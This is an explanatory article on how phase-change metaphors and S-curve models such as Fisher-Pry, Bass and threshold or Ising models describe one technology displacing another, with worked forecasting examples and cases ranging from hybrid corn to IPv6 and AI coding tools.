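# Phase-change comparisons and S-curve models of how new technologies displace old ones, and how well they forecast

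## What is claimed when technological change is compared to melting ice or drawn as an S-curve?

Phase-change comparisons and S-curve models both describe how a new technology takes over from an old one. A phase-change comparison likens the takeover to ice melting or water boiling, where little seems to happen as the temperature rises until the substance turns into something that behaves differently. An S-curve plots the share of a market or population that the new technology has won by each year. The curve starts low, steepens, and flattens out at a level that forecasters call the ceiling. Essayists and social theorists tend to prefer the phase-change comparison, while forecasters tend to prefer the curve because they can extend it past the last year of data. Some writers use both together, including the think tank RethinkX, which forecasts what it calls "phase change disruption".

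### Ice, water and steam

The Australian economist Nicholas Gruen compared the telephone network becoming the internet to ice becoming water when warmed. He made the comparison in his foreword to Deloitte's *The future of exchanging value*, a report on bitcoin and other new means of payment, and posted the foreword on the blog Club Troppo in February 2016 as *The internet of money wherefore art thou?* The telephone network had to connect one point to another before anyone could speak, and the companies that ran it charged far above cost for extras such as texts and international roaming. On the internet, data travel in packets, and each node forwards other nodes' packets in exchange for having its own forwarded. Anyone with a good product can put it online, where everyone can reach it.

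Gruen thought finance was still at the telephone stage. When he paid an American airline, a bank charged him a commission of about 2 percent, while large companies paid a twentieth of that for the same service. He wrote that people were looking for an "internet of money" that would displace the biggest banks.

Gruen wrote that engineers had repurposed the telephone hardware to "also" deliver the internet. The word "also" complicates the comparison to melting ice, because a telephone line that carries data as well is still a telephone line, unlike ice, which stops being ice when it melts.

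The comparison is much older than the telephone. In *Science of Logic*, Hegel argued against the maxim that nature makes no leaps. He held that a thing can grow or shrink over some range without changing its nature, until it reaches a point where its quality changes and the transition is "a leap". Cooling water, he wrote, "does not become hard little by little" (quoted in Burbidge 1997, *On rupture, closure and dialectic*). Engels, in *Dialectics of Nature*, made this a general law and asserted that it also held "at every step" in human history, but he took his examples from physics and chemistry because, he said, the quantities there can be measured accurately. Anyone who applies the comparison to society therefore has to identify a quantity that corresponds to temperature and the value at which the system tips, and Gruen named neither.

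The best-known social use of the melting image comes from the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman. His *Liquid Modernity* (2000) contrasted a "solid" modern society of lasting jobs and institutions with a "liquid" one in which people must stay ready to change. Bauman questioned whether these were two separate stages with a melting point between them. The *Introduction* (2026) to a recent volume on his work opens with his question, "Was not modernity a process of 'liquefaction' from the start?" In a passage that Belshaw (2011) discusses, Bauman wrote that people first melted the old solids because they found them not solid enough, and that if anything allows the two phases to be put in order, it is a change in the purpose of the melting. Such a change is a matter of interpretation and cannot be measured as a threshold.

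Carlos Scolari, who writes on media, added a gaseous stage in CCCB Lab's *Fahrenheit 212. The Gaseous Society*. He argued that a liquid still flows somewhere, as a river flows to the sea, whereas short videos and scraps of media now collide like molecules of gas. He saw the same change in work, where some delivery riders do not regard what they do for a platform as a job. Society, he wrote, has passed 212 degrees Fahrenheit, the boiling point of water, but the figure is only decorative because he named no social quantity that has reached it. He asked whether the cause was the move from broadcasting to networks, the mobile phone or TikTok, and replied that he wished the answer were simple. He also conceded that it may be best to treat the solid, liquid and gaseous models as "simultaneous and superimposed", with one of them dominant, and noted that old factory production lines still run.

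Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, used the same imagery to reach the opposite conclusion. In *AI is a Liquid, Not a Solid* (June 2025), he argued that AI will not "freeze or crystallize" one day into a well-defined artificial general intelligence, because the amount of AI is a matter of degree. Users can pay for more or less computation before a model answers, companies run more or fewer copies of a model as demand changes, and the field advances in small increments. He concluded that there is no decisive threshold for one company to cross alone. He also wrote that ideas leak quickly between developers, while chip manufacturing, which he described as more viscous, spreads slowly.

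In *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison described the coding models of November 2025 as incremental improvements that nevertheless crossed "an invisible line", after which tools that had often made mistakes became reliable enough for daily use. This is compatible with Brundage's denial of a single threshold for the whole field, because Willison describes many small ones, each for a particular kind of work. Willison's evidence is his own experience, though, and such thresholds are hard to recognize as they happen. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026), he could not decide whether the newest model marked another such point or "just another incremental improvement".

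### Four kinds of change

Saying that a new technology is "taking over" can mean several things. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through the people, firms or countries that could use it. *Substitution* happens when the new technology gains share of a given use at the old one's expense. *Displacement* is stronger, because the old system must shrink in absolute terms. *Improvement in performance* means that the technology itself gets better, for example faster, cheaper or more reliable, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

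An invented example shows how substitution, displacement, diffusion and performance differ. Suppose that the people of a country send 100 million letters a year and no electronic messages. Ten years later they send 120 million letters and 180 million messages. Messages now make up 60 percent of the correspondence, so substitution is well advanced, but there has been no displacement, because the post office carries more letters than before. The proportion of households that have ever sent a message would measure diffusion, and the time a message takes to arrive would measure performance.

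Real reports tend to mix these claims. In a January 2026 post covered by The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, the AI developer Andrej Karpathy said that in November he had written about 80 percent of his code by hand and left 20 percent to AI agents, and that in December the proportions were reversed. This is substitution within one person's work. He suspected that the same was happening to a double-digit percentage of engineers, which is a guess about diffusion. Code with Andrea (2026) quotes his explanation that the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" and caused a "phase shift in software engineering", a claim about performance and its consequences. He offered little evidence about displacement. He said the main effect for him was taking on projects that had not been worth the effort before, so part of the agents' share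 was new work.

A technology has a *network effect* when it becomes more useful to each user as others adopt it. A telephone, for example, is useless if nobody else has one. Network effects help whichever system is already large, so they hold a newcomer back at first and may speed it up later. Engineers designed IPv6 in 1998 to succeed IPv4, the internet's older addressing system. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services* says IPv6 faced a "chicken-and-egg cycle of adoption": services had little reason to support it while few users had it, and users had little reason to adopt it while few services supported it.

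A *regime shift* is a lasting change in how a system behaves, not just in its size or speed. A telephone network that doubles its subscribers and halves its prices has only grown, but it enters a new regime if anyone can start offering a service over it without first making a deal with the telephone company. Gruen claims a regime shift in the passage on prices and reciprocal help between nodes.

### Five claims in one image

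A writer who compares technological change to melting ice may be making any of five claims. Each needs its own evidence, and different observations would count against each one.

1. *The new system works by different rules.* This fails if the old patterns of price, access and control reappear on the new equipment. Suppose that an internet of money carried every payment in the world and still charged households twenty times the margin it charged large companies. Gruen would then have his new network without the change he hoped for.

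2. *The change is sudden.* Anyone who says so has to say what it is sudden in comparison with, since even a pond at its freezing point takes time to freeze. Reasonable yardsticks are the working life of the old equipment and the pace of whatever drives the change. If a technology gains a few points of share each year while its price falls a few percent each year, that counts against suddenness, however large the eventual total.

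3. *The change cannot be reversed.* The evidence against this would be users going back once the original cause has gone, for example when a subsidy ends and sales of the older product recover. In many takeovers nobody ever removes the cause, and then the absence of a return proves little. Ice is also an odd image for permanence, because water refreezes. When Bauman wanted to express permanence he changed the metaphor: "What has been cut apart cannot be glued back together."

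4. *The old system disappears.* Here the figure to check is the old system's absolute use. If that holds steady or rises, the claim is false, even where the newcomer has most of the market. Scolari's surviving production lines already count against it in his own case.

5. *The timing can be predicted.* Only a dated forecast can fail this test. Gruen gave no date for finance, and Scolari announced that society had already boiled. Physicists can state the melting point of ice because they can melt it as often as they like, whereas the telephone network gave rise to the internet only once.

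Writers who use the phase-change comparison therefore need not agree on anything else. Gruen claimed that communication had new rules and hoped the big banks would be displaced. Scolari also claimed that there were new rules, but denied that older technologies would disappear. Brundage denied that the change would be sudden, but still urged governments to plan for rapid diffusion.

### A curve and a jump

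A forecaster who draws an S-curve of market share makes narrower claims. The share passes through every level on the way up and spends an appreciable time at each. It grows fastest at the *inflection point*, then slows as it approaches the ceiling. (Willison and many other writers use "inflection point" loosely for the moment when things take off, which comes much earlier on an S-curve.) The curve gives no information about rules, and the old system can still be growing while the new one's share rises.

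In a jump, the new system's share stays near zero while conditions change around it, then rises almost at once to nearly 100%. The early figures on an S-curve give a forecaster some information about the later ones, but the figures before a jump are flat, so extending them gives a forecast of no change.

The same change can look like a jump at one scale and a curve at another. A household replaces its telephone on a particular day, but a million households doing so on different days produce a smooth rise in adoption. A rise that took fifteen years, in turn, looks like a jump on a chart that covers five centuries.

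The ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew, shows a curve and a jump in the same event. Its computers, or hosts, exchanged data under rules called NCP, which its managers decided to replace with TCP/IP, the rules that the internet still uses. Postel (1981), in *NCP/TCP transition plan*, set the switch for 1 January 1983 and gave figures, which he called "rather speculative", for how many hosts would use NCP, TCP or both in the months before. Adding his categories gives the number of hosts able to use each protocol.

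| Date in the plan | All hosts | Able to use TCP | Able to use NCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1982 | 200 | 22 (11%) | 198 |
| May 1982 | 220 | 85 (39%) | 195 |
| September 1982 | 230 | 145 (63%) | 185 |
| December 1982 | 245 | 225 (92%) | 175 |
| 31 December 1982 | 250 | 250 (100%) | 170 |
| 1 January 1983 | 250 | 250 (100%) | 0 |

Adoption of TCP climbs through the whole year, while use of NCP barely shrinks until the last night, when it vanishes. The network effect is also visible. In January 1982 a host with only TCP could reach 21 others directly and a host with only NCP could reach 197, so Postel arranged for some machines to relay traffic between the two groups. Without a deadline, few hosts would have had a reason to move first, so the switch is a poor match for melting ice, where no one sets the date. In practice, some hosts missed the deadline. According to Hochschule Offenburg,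 those that explained themselves usually got a grace period, and the managers cut off any that had not converted by spring.

IPv6 has had no such deadline. Google's record of how its users connect begins in 2008 and shows no leap of the kind Engels described. Ford (2026) reports that IPv6 first passed half of those users on 28 March 2026, at 50.10 percent, 28 years after it was designed. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) explains that the figure is the share of users who reach Google's services over IPv6, and that uptake varies around the world. The figure measures the diffusion of IPv6. It does not show whether IPv4 use has shrunk, or by how much, because a user who reaches Google over IPv6 may still reach other sites over IPv4.

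## How does an S-curve substitution forecast work?

A substitution forecast starts from the share of a market that a new technology has won. The forecaster assumes that the share will follow an S-curve, usually the symmetric logistic curve. They use the early figures to find how steep the curve is, then extend it to estimate the share in later years. The arithmetic is short enough to do by hand. The result depends heavily on assuming that the steepness will stay constant and that the forecaster knows the share at which the curve will level off.

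### From hybrid corn to a general model

Hybrid corn seed came into large-scale use in the United States in the 1930s, but farmers in some places adopted it much sooner and faster than farmers elsewhere. In *Hybrid Corn*, the economist Zvi Griliches (1957) fitted a logistic curve to the adoption figures for each state and crop-reporting district. He summarized adoption in each area by the curve's origin, slope and ceiling, then tried to explain why these differed from place to place.

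The origin was the year in which hybrid seed reached 10 percent of an area's corn acreage. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that parts of Iowa reached that level in 1936, and parts of Alabama and Georgia only after 1948. Griliches attributed the gap mainly to supply. Breeders had to develop hybrids for each locality, and seed companies went first to the areas where they could sell the most.

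The slope measured how fast farmers switched once they could buy the seed. A slope of 1.00 meant four years to go from 12 to 88 percent, and a slope of 0.5 meant eight. Griliches attributed the differences in slope largely to profit. Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than the old varieties almost everywhere, so a farmer who had been getting 50 bushels an acre gained 7.5 to 10, while one who had been getting 20 gained only 3 or 4. A large gain was also easier to notice amid the usual variation in harvests.

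Ceilings also varied by region. By 1959 nearly all the corn in most of the Corn Belt was hybrid, but western Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had levelled off at 30 to 60 percent, because hybrid seed was often unprofitable on poor, dry land. Griliches warned that a ceiling would change if breeders improved the hybrids or the market for corn got better.

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, studied how twelve innovations spread among firms in four industries, which Stokey (2018), in *Diffusion*, lists as bituminous coal, iron and steel, brewing and railroads. As Metcalfe (2005) explains in *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation*, Mansfield assumed that the proportion of remaining firms adopting an innovation in the next period would depend on how many firms had already adopted it, how profitable it was and how much it cost to install. He approximated this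 unknown relationship by its first few terms, which gave a logistic curve. Profitability and capital cost then accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in how quickly the twelve innovations spread.

Mansfield counted the firms that had begun to use an innovation. The share of firms using it can be much higher than the share of work done with it. When he later studied 30 randomly chosen railroads, he found that more than 70 percent had taken over eight years to switch completely to diesel locomotives.

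In *A simple substitution model of technological change*, Fisher and Pry (1971) kept the curve but left out the profit and cost variables. They considered two products that meet the same need and tracked the newer product's share of the combined market. According to *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Peterka and Fleck, 1978), their basic assumption was that the newer product's percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the old product's remaining share. If the newer product's share grows by 20 percent a year when the old product still has almost the whole market, it grows by 10 percent a year when the old product has half. The model also holds the curve's steepness constant and sets its ceiling at 100 percent, so in the model a substitution under way always runs to completion.

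Fisher and Pry fitted the model to 17 substitutions. Ten appear here, with the takeover time (the years the new technology took to go from 10 to 90 percent of the market) and the year it reached half the market.

| New product | Old product | Takeover time (years) | Year of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber | Natural rubber | 58 | 1956 |
| Margarine | Butter | 56 | 1957 |
| Water-based house paint | Oil-based house paint | 43 | 1967 |
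| Open-hearth steel | Bessemer steel | 42 | 1907 |
| Plastic floors in homes | Hardwood floors | 25 | 1966 |
| Organic insecticides | Inorganic insecticides | 19 | 1946 |
| Plastics in cars | Metal in cars | 16 | 1981 |
| Basic-oxygen steel | Open-hearth steel | 10.5 | 1968 |
| Detergent (US) | Soap | 8.75 | 1951 |
| Detergent (Japan) | Soap | 8.25 | 1962 |

When Fisher and Pry rescaled time so that every takeover had the same length, the 17 histories fell close to a single curve. The main exception was synthetic rubber, which a large wartime effort pushed away from the curve in the 1940s. The row for plastics in cars was partly a forecast, because its date was still ten years away when the paper appeared.

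Every newcomer on the list was gaining ground, so the list is good evidence about the shape of successful takeovers but not about how many newcomers reach 5 percent and then stall. A technology that completes a takeover can also be displaced later. Open-hearth steel won half its market from Bessemer steel by 1907 and had lost half to basic-oxygen steel by 1968. Cesare Marchetti later extended the model to several energy sources competing at once.

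### Why the data fall on a straight line

Let f be the newcomer's share, as a fraction of the market, and t the time in years. Fisher and Pry's assumption is then

df/dt = k f (1 − f)

where k is a constant that sets the speed. At the start 1 − f is close to 1, so the share grows almost exponentially at a rate of k a year. Growth in percentage points is fastest at f = 0.5, where it equals k/4 a year, and then slows because there is less and less of the old product to replace.

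To solve the equation, divide both sides by f(1 − f). Since 1/[f(1 − f)] is the same as 1/f + 1/(1 − f), integrating gives

ln f − ln(1 − f) = ln[f/(1 − f)] = k(t − h)

where h is the year in which the newcomer has half the market. Solving for the share gives the logistic curve itself, f = 1/[1 + exp(−k(t − h))].

The quantity f/(1 − f) is the ratio of the new technology's market share to the old one's. It is 1 to 9 when the new technology has 10 percent of the market, 1 to 1 at the halfway point and 9 to 1 at 90 percent. In the model, this ratio grows by the same factor every year, so its logarithm follows a straight line with slope k that crosses zero in year h. A forecaster can therefore plot ln[f/(1 − f)] against time, draw a straight line through the points and extend it.

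Over the takeover time, the ratio of new to old rises from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so the takeover time is ln 81 divided by k, or about 4.39/k. Synthetic rubber's 58 years correspond to a k of about 0.08 a year, and Japanese detergent's 8.25 years to about 0.53.

Fisher and Pry worked with shares because shares behave more regularly than volumes. A boom or slump changes the total amount of steel a country makes, but it need not change the proportion that comes from one kind of furnace. However, a forecast of share alone can't be used to date the fall in the old product's sales. In Japan, sales of soap and detergent both grew for a time in the 1950s, when demand was rising fast. In the model, the old product's share shrinks at a rate of kf a year, where f is the new product's share, so its volume starts to fall only when kf exceeds the growth rate of the whole market. With k at 0.25 and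 a market growing by 5 percent a year, the old product's sales keep growing until the new product has 20 percent of the market.

### A forecast from two readings

Suppose that a technology has 5 percent of a market in year 0 and 10 percent in year 3. The logarithm of the new-to-old ratio is ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94 in year 0 and ln(0.10/0.90) = −2.20 in year 3. It rises by 0.75 in three years, so k is about 0.25 a year. At that rate, the logarithm reaches zero in about year 12, when the technology has half the market, because it has to rise 2.94 from its year 0 value. The takeover time is 4.39 divided by the more precise k of 0.249, or about 17.6 years.

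If the second survey reading was one percentage point too high and should have been 9 percent, k falls to 0.21. The midpoint then comes two years later, in year 14, and the takeover time lengthens to about 21 years.

The ceiling affects the forecast even more. If half the customers can never use the new technology, its true ceiling is 50 percent of the market. The forecaster should then use the share of that ceiling, which is 10 percent in year 0 and 20 percent in year 3. The same steps give a k of 0.27 and a share of about 37 percent of the whole market in year 12.

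| Year | 100% ceiling, 10% in year 3 | 100% ceiling, 9% in year 3 | 50% ceiling, 10% in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 10% | 9% | 10% |
| 6 | 19% | 16% | 18% |
| 9 | 33% | 26% | 28% |
| 12 | 51% | 40% | 37% |
| 18 | 82% | 70% | 47% |

The forecasts for the two ceilings differ by one percentage point in year 6, which few market surveys could detect, and by 35 points in year 18. Errors in individual figures affect a line fitted through ten points much less than a line through two. But extra readings help much less in estimating the ceiling while they all come from the bottom of the curve, where every ceiling gives nearly the same shape. A forecaster needs other evidence for the ceiling, such as Griliches's knowledge of which land was too dry for hybrid seed to be profitable.

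### First buyers and successive generations

A logistic curve cannot start from zero, because when the new technology's share f is zero, its growth rate kf(1 − f) is zero too. This does not matter for a forecast that starts at 5 percent, but it does for a company that has not yet sold anything. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, proposed a model that can start from zero and tested it on historical data for eleven consumer durables. The model predicted the timing and size of the sales peak well.

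Bass's equation, in the notation that Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, use, is

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

Here F is the fraction of eventual buyers who have already bought. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the rate at which people buy regardless of what others have done, and the coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much more likely people become to buy as the number of owners grows. The equation reduces to the logistic when p is zero. If q is zero, sales are highest on the first day and decline from then on, so cumulative sales don't follow an S-curve.

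For a product with a million eventual buyers, a p of 0.02 and a q of 0.40, sales begin at a rate of 20,000 a year. They peak at about 110,000 a year after ln(q/p)/(p + q) = 7.1 years, when roughly nine-tenths of purchases come from the imitation term. Halving p to 0.01 delays the peak to year 9. The equation gives every remaining customer the same chance of buying at any given time, p + qF, even though Bass explained the model in terms of innovators and imitators.

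Bass's model describes diffusion among first-time buyers. It contains no older product, so on its own it cannot show substitution. Norton and Bass added that in 1987 for products that come in generations, such as successive kinds of computer chip. Let F1 and F2 be the Bass curves for the first and second generations, each starting at its own launch. Let b1 and b2 be the number of potential buyers that each generation adds, multiplied by how often each of them buys. Sales of the two generations are then

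S1 = b1 F1 (1 − F2)

S2 = F2 (b2 + b1 F1)

The second generation takes a fraction F2 of the sales the first would otherwise have made and adds customers of its own. Suppose b1 is 100 units a year and b2 is 50, and that F1 has reached 0.9 and F2 has reached 0.4. The first generation would have sold 90 units but now sells 54. The second sells 56, of which 36 come from the first and 20 from new customers. When a third generation arrives, it takes a fraction F3 of everything the second would have sold, including the sales the second had taken from the first, and adds customers of its own.

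A forecaster can use the formulas to tell substitution from displacement, because they give amounts as well as shares. If the second generation arrives while the first is still spreading quickly, F1 can grow faster than 1 − F2 shrinks, and sales of both generations rise for a while. But the formulas do not separate first purchases from repeat purchases. Langrené and colleagues note that this makes it hard to track how many people own each generation, and that a later version of the model counts the two kinds of purchase separately.

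### Different causes of the same curve

Griliches chose the logistic curve because it fitted the data and was convenient. He later described time in his curve as "essentially exogenous", meaning that the share depended on the date and the equation included no reason for farmers to switch. Other researchers have since derived the same curve from at least three quite different causes.

Imitation is the best-known explanation for the S-curve. *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth* (David, 2003) describes the simplest version, in which people learn about an innovation the way they catch an infection. If people meet at random, the chance that a meeting brings together a user and a non-user is proportional to f(1 − f), where f is the share of people who use the innovation. If a fixed proportion of those meetings leads to an adoption, f grows at the rate kf(1 − f), where k depends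 on how persuasive the users are.

*Investment out of profits* gives the same equation without anyone persuading anyone. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, assumed that an established technology has to pay for its own growth. Its producers earn the market price minus their cost on each unit and spend the earnings on new capacity, so their output grows at the rate

(price − unit cost) / (investment needed per unit of yearly capacity)

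If two technologies sell at the same price and need the same investment, subtracting the old one's growth rate from the new one's cancels the price and leaves the cost difference divided by the investment. This is k, the rate at which the logarithm of the new-to-old ratio rises. If the new method makes a unit for a dollar less, and a unit of yearly capacity costs four dollars to build, k is 0.25 a year, as in the worked example.

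With this derivation, a forecaster could in principle calculate k from engineering costs before the new technology has any market share to measure. But the cost advantage must hold steady for decades, which the introduction to Peterka and Fleck's volume describes as "perhaps a weak point". Spinrad (1980), in *Market Substitution Models and Economic Parameters*, added that Peterka's equation implicitly sets prices so that profits are just large enough to pay for expansion, a rule that belongs to a centrally planned economy. He built two versions for market economies and found that they had the same mathematical form.

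Spinrad also asked why investors do not put all their money into the best technology at once. If they did, a small change in costs could switch all of the industry's new construction from one technology to another, and the smooth S-curve would look much more like a jump. He explained the S-curve by investors' caution as well as their pursuit of profit. Cautious investors prefer whatever is already common because they can be more confident of how it will perform.

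*Differences among adopters* are a third route, which requires neither imitation nor ignorance. David developed it in the 1960s while studying the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that saved harvest labor on American grain farms. A reaper cost the same however much wheat a farmer grew, so it paid only on farms above a certain size. As wages rose relative to the cost of the machine, that size fell and more farms passed it. Each farmer bought a reaper as soon as it was worthwhile, and adoption took years only because farms differed in size.

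David shows that this produces a logistic curve if farm sizes follow a bell-like distribution called the log-logistic and the break-even size falls at a constant percentage rate. In that case k is the rate of fall multiplied by a number that describes how tightly farm sizes cluster. Suppose that this number is 2.5, and that the break-even size starts at 3.25 times the median farm size and falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year. Then k is 0.25, about 5 percent of farms can use the machine at first, and half of all farms have it just before year 12. The share of farms with the machine follows the worked example almost exactly.

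David calls most of these explanations "observationally equivalent", meaning that we can't distinguish them using data on the share alone. But k has a different meaning in different explanations. Griliches read a steep slope as a sign that hybrid seed was very profitable, whereas David points out that k in the reaper model gives no information about how profitable the machine is.

The value of k depends partly on where the forecaster draws the boundaries of the market. David notes that if Griliches had pooled all the states into one national curve, it would have been flatter than most of the state curves, because Iowa started so much earlier than Alabama. A reader who took slope as a measure of profit would then conclude that hybrid corn was less profitable nationally than in most states.

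Griliches faced a related difficulty when rural sociologists objected that he had ignored farmers' beliefs and social contacts. He thought these factors tended to cancel out over large areas, but he admitted that poor corn and poor people went together so closely in the United States that he could seldom tell which had slowed adoption. Exceptions such as the dry western edge of the Corn Belt were useful because the land there was poor for corn but the farmers were not especially poor.

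Conversely, a process of the logistic kind need not produce a logistic curve. Metcalfe points out that k and the ceiling can both change during a takeover. Suppliers improve the new product as they gain experience, and makers of the old one may improve theirs in response, as builders of sailing ships did when steam arrived. Many real curves grow fastest before the halfway point, rather than at it as a logistic curve does.

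The cause of a technology's spread matters to a forecaster as soon as conditions change. Suppose the technology in the worked example has reached 19 percent of the market in year 6, and its price then stops falling relative to the labor it saves. If it has been spreading by imitation among people who would already profit from it, it should still reach about half the market in year 12. If it has been spreading because the break-even size was falling, nobody new has a reason to buy it, and it stays at 19 percent. Both cases would have given the forecaster the same straight line up to year 6.

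## What would make a change of technology a true phase transition?

A phase transition is a change in the collective state of a system when an outside condition passes a threshold. Ice and steam are made of the same water molecules and differ only in how the molecules are arranged. By analogy, a new technology's takeover of a market would be a phase transition if users influenced one another so strongly that a small improvement in price or quality could move the whole market from one stable state to another. Physicists and economists have built models of such markets. These models help to show what evidence would distinguish such a market from one where people simply adopt the technology one after another.

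### Melting, boiling and the critical point

Physicists call the outside condition the *control parameter*. For water it is the temperature or the pressure. They call the quantity that differs between the phases the *order parameter*. Density can be the order parameter for water and steam, since at 100 °C and normal pressure steam takes up about 1,600 times as much space as the same mass of liquid water.

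Melting and boiling are *abrupt* transitions, in which the order parameter jumps from one value to another. They also absorb heat, called *latent heat*, without any rise in temperature. Melting a kilogram of ice at 0 °C takes about 334 kilojoules, and the same amount of heat would warm the meltwater to about 80 °C. Boiling a kilogram of water at 100 °C into steam takes about 2,257 kilojoules. Because of latent heat, a transition that is abrupt with respect to temperature can still be slow in time, which is why a pond at its freezing point takes so long to freeze.

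Water can also stay liquid below 0 °C, and very small, pure droplets can reach nearly −40 °C before they freeze. This *supercooling* is possible because ice has to grow from a seed crystal, and a crystal below a certain size shrinks instead of growing. If water freezes at −10 °C and then warms to −5 °C, it stays frozen, although it was liquid at −5 °C on the way down. This dependence on a system's history as well as on present conditions is called *hysteresis*.

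Other transitions are *continuous*. A magnetized piece of iron loses its magnetization gradually as it heats up and has none left at about 770 °C, with no latent heat or supercooling. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto, 2007) describes the standard model of this change, the Ising model. Each atom is a small magnet that points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbors, while heat disturbs the alignment at random. Most of the atoms in the material line up below a critical temperature, but only small patches do above it.

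Water can become steam without boiling. The difference in density between liquid water and steam shrinks as temperature and pressure rise, and it vanishes at the *critical point*, which is 374 °C and 22.1 megapascals, or about 220 times atmospheric pressure. If an engineer compressed cold water beyond that pressure, heated it past 374 °C and then released the pressure, the water would become steam and its density would change smoothly throughout. So a large difference between two states does not show that the system jumped from one to the other.

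### Thresholds in a crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a crowd can tip even though each member follows a simple rule. He defined a person's threshold as the proportion of the group that must act before the benefits of joining exceed the costs for that person. His main example was a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as more people take part. He listed the spread of innovations as another application, such as women in Korean villages who might wait to use birth control until enough of their neighbors did.

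In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the crowd is almost the same, but the riot ends with a single rioter. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a demented troublemaker among them.

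In general, let r(t) be the share of the group that has joined by step t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the process stops at an equilibrium, where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation of the thresholds grows, the equilibrium rises slowly to about six rioters. When the standard deviation passes about 12.2, the equilibrium leaps to nearly 100. The average person is as reluctant as before, but the crowd now has enough people with low thresholds to bring in the rest.

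If the crowd's thresholds vary even more, with a standard deviation above about 40, the equation has only one equilibrium whatever the average threshold is. Gradually lowering everyone's threshold would then raise participation smoothly, without a jump.

Chance also blurs the tipping point in small groups. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 gathering at random in a city whose inhabitants had the evenly spread thresholds of his first example. About 37 percent of crowds would have nobody with threshold 0, and another 14 percent would have one such person but nobody with threshold 1. More than half the crowds would end with no rioters or one, although the city as a whole has the thresholds for a full riot. Water has a sharp melting point because a kilogram of it contains more than 10²⁵ molecules, but an industry with a few dozen firms could not have so sharp a threshold.

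### A market in one equation

Granovetter's thresholds stay fixed while the crowd reacts. To describe a technology that gets cheaper or better, a model also needs an outside condition that changes. *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions I* (Brock and Durlauf, 2001) gives each person a private benefit from a choice, a benefit from choosing as others do, and a random personal element. In this model, more than one equilibrium can exist once the social benefit is strong enough.

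Physicists arrived at a similar model from the study of magnets with impurities, which they call the *random-field Ising model*. In its social version, each person adopts the technology if three influences add up to more than zero: a fixed personal inclination, the outside condition and the behavior of other people. If everyone responds to the overall level of adoption, and personal tastes follow a bell-like logistic distribution, both models lead to

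m = tanh(b + Km)

Here tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The value of m is −1 when nobody has adopted the technology and 1 when everybody has, so the adoption share is (1 + m)/2. The technology's appeal, b, combines its price and quality relative to the old one's, and is zero when a typical person would be indifferent between the two technologies. K measures how strongly people imitate each other relative to how much their tastes vary, so more varied tastes lower K even if people imitate each other just as strongly.

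Suppose a few extra people adopt the technology and raise m by 0.01. The sum b + Km then rises by 0.01K, which can raise m by up to another 0.01K. With K = 0.5, the successive rounds add at most 0.005, 0.0025 and so on, so imitation amplifies the initial rise to at most 0.02 in total before dying out. With K above 1, each round can be larger than the one before, until few people remain who are easy to persuade. The table gives the equilibrium shares for both cases.

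| Appeal b | K = 0.5 | K = 1.5, b rising | K = 1.5, b falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| −0.22 | 30% | 4% | 4% |
| −0.20 | 32% | 4% | 82% |
| 0 | 50% | 7% | 93% |
| 0.20 | 68% | 18% | 96% |
| 0.22 | 70% | 96% | 96% |
| 0.50 | 84% | 98% | 98% |

With K = 0.5, adoption rises smoothly with b and falls back along the same path. With K = 1.5, adoption rises gradually to about 21 percent, then jumps to about 96 percent when b passes 0.21. If the technology then loses its appeal, most people keep using it until b drops below −0.21, when adoption collapses from about 79 percent to 4 percent. Between those two values of b, the market has two stable states, and its history determines which one it is in.

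A jump is possible only when K is greater than 1, so K = 1 corresponds to water's critical point. Like water, a market can go around this point. Suppose b is −0.3 and K is 1.5, which gives 3 percent adoption. Engineers then build adapters that let the new technology work with the old one, so people depend less on what others use and K falls to 0.5. Adoption rises to 25 percent. As b improves to 0.3, adoption climbs to 75 percent, and when the adapters disappear and K returns to 1.5, it reaches 97 percent without ever having jumped. Postel planned adapters of this kind, relays between the ARPANET's TCP and NCP hosts.

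### Which parts of the physics carry over

| Water | Nearest counterpart in technology | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature or pressure (control parameter) | The new technology's appeal, b | Partial: price is measurable, but appeal as a whole is not |
| Density (order parameter) | Share of users | Good |
| Critical point | Strength of imitation at which jumps become possible, K = 1 | Exact in the model, but hard to locate in a real market |
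| Supercooling | A better technology that few people use | Good if its usefulness depends on other users |
| Seed crystal | A cluster of early users who influence one another | Good in simulations |
| Hysteresis | Users who stay after a subsidy ends | Good, but durable equipment can have the same effect |
| Latent heat | None | Switching costs are only loosely similar |

Switching costs resemble latent heat in that a market has to absorb them before the change is complete. But latent heat is a fixed amount per kilogram, and water releases all of it when it refreezes. A company that returns to its old software does not recover what it spent on retraining staff, and may have to pay to retrain them again. No other quantity in a market is conserved as energy is, either. Water's melting point also stays the same from one experiment to the next, whereas b and K can both change as a technology develops.

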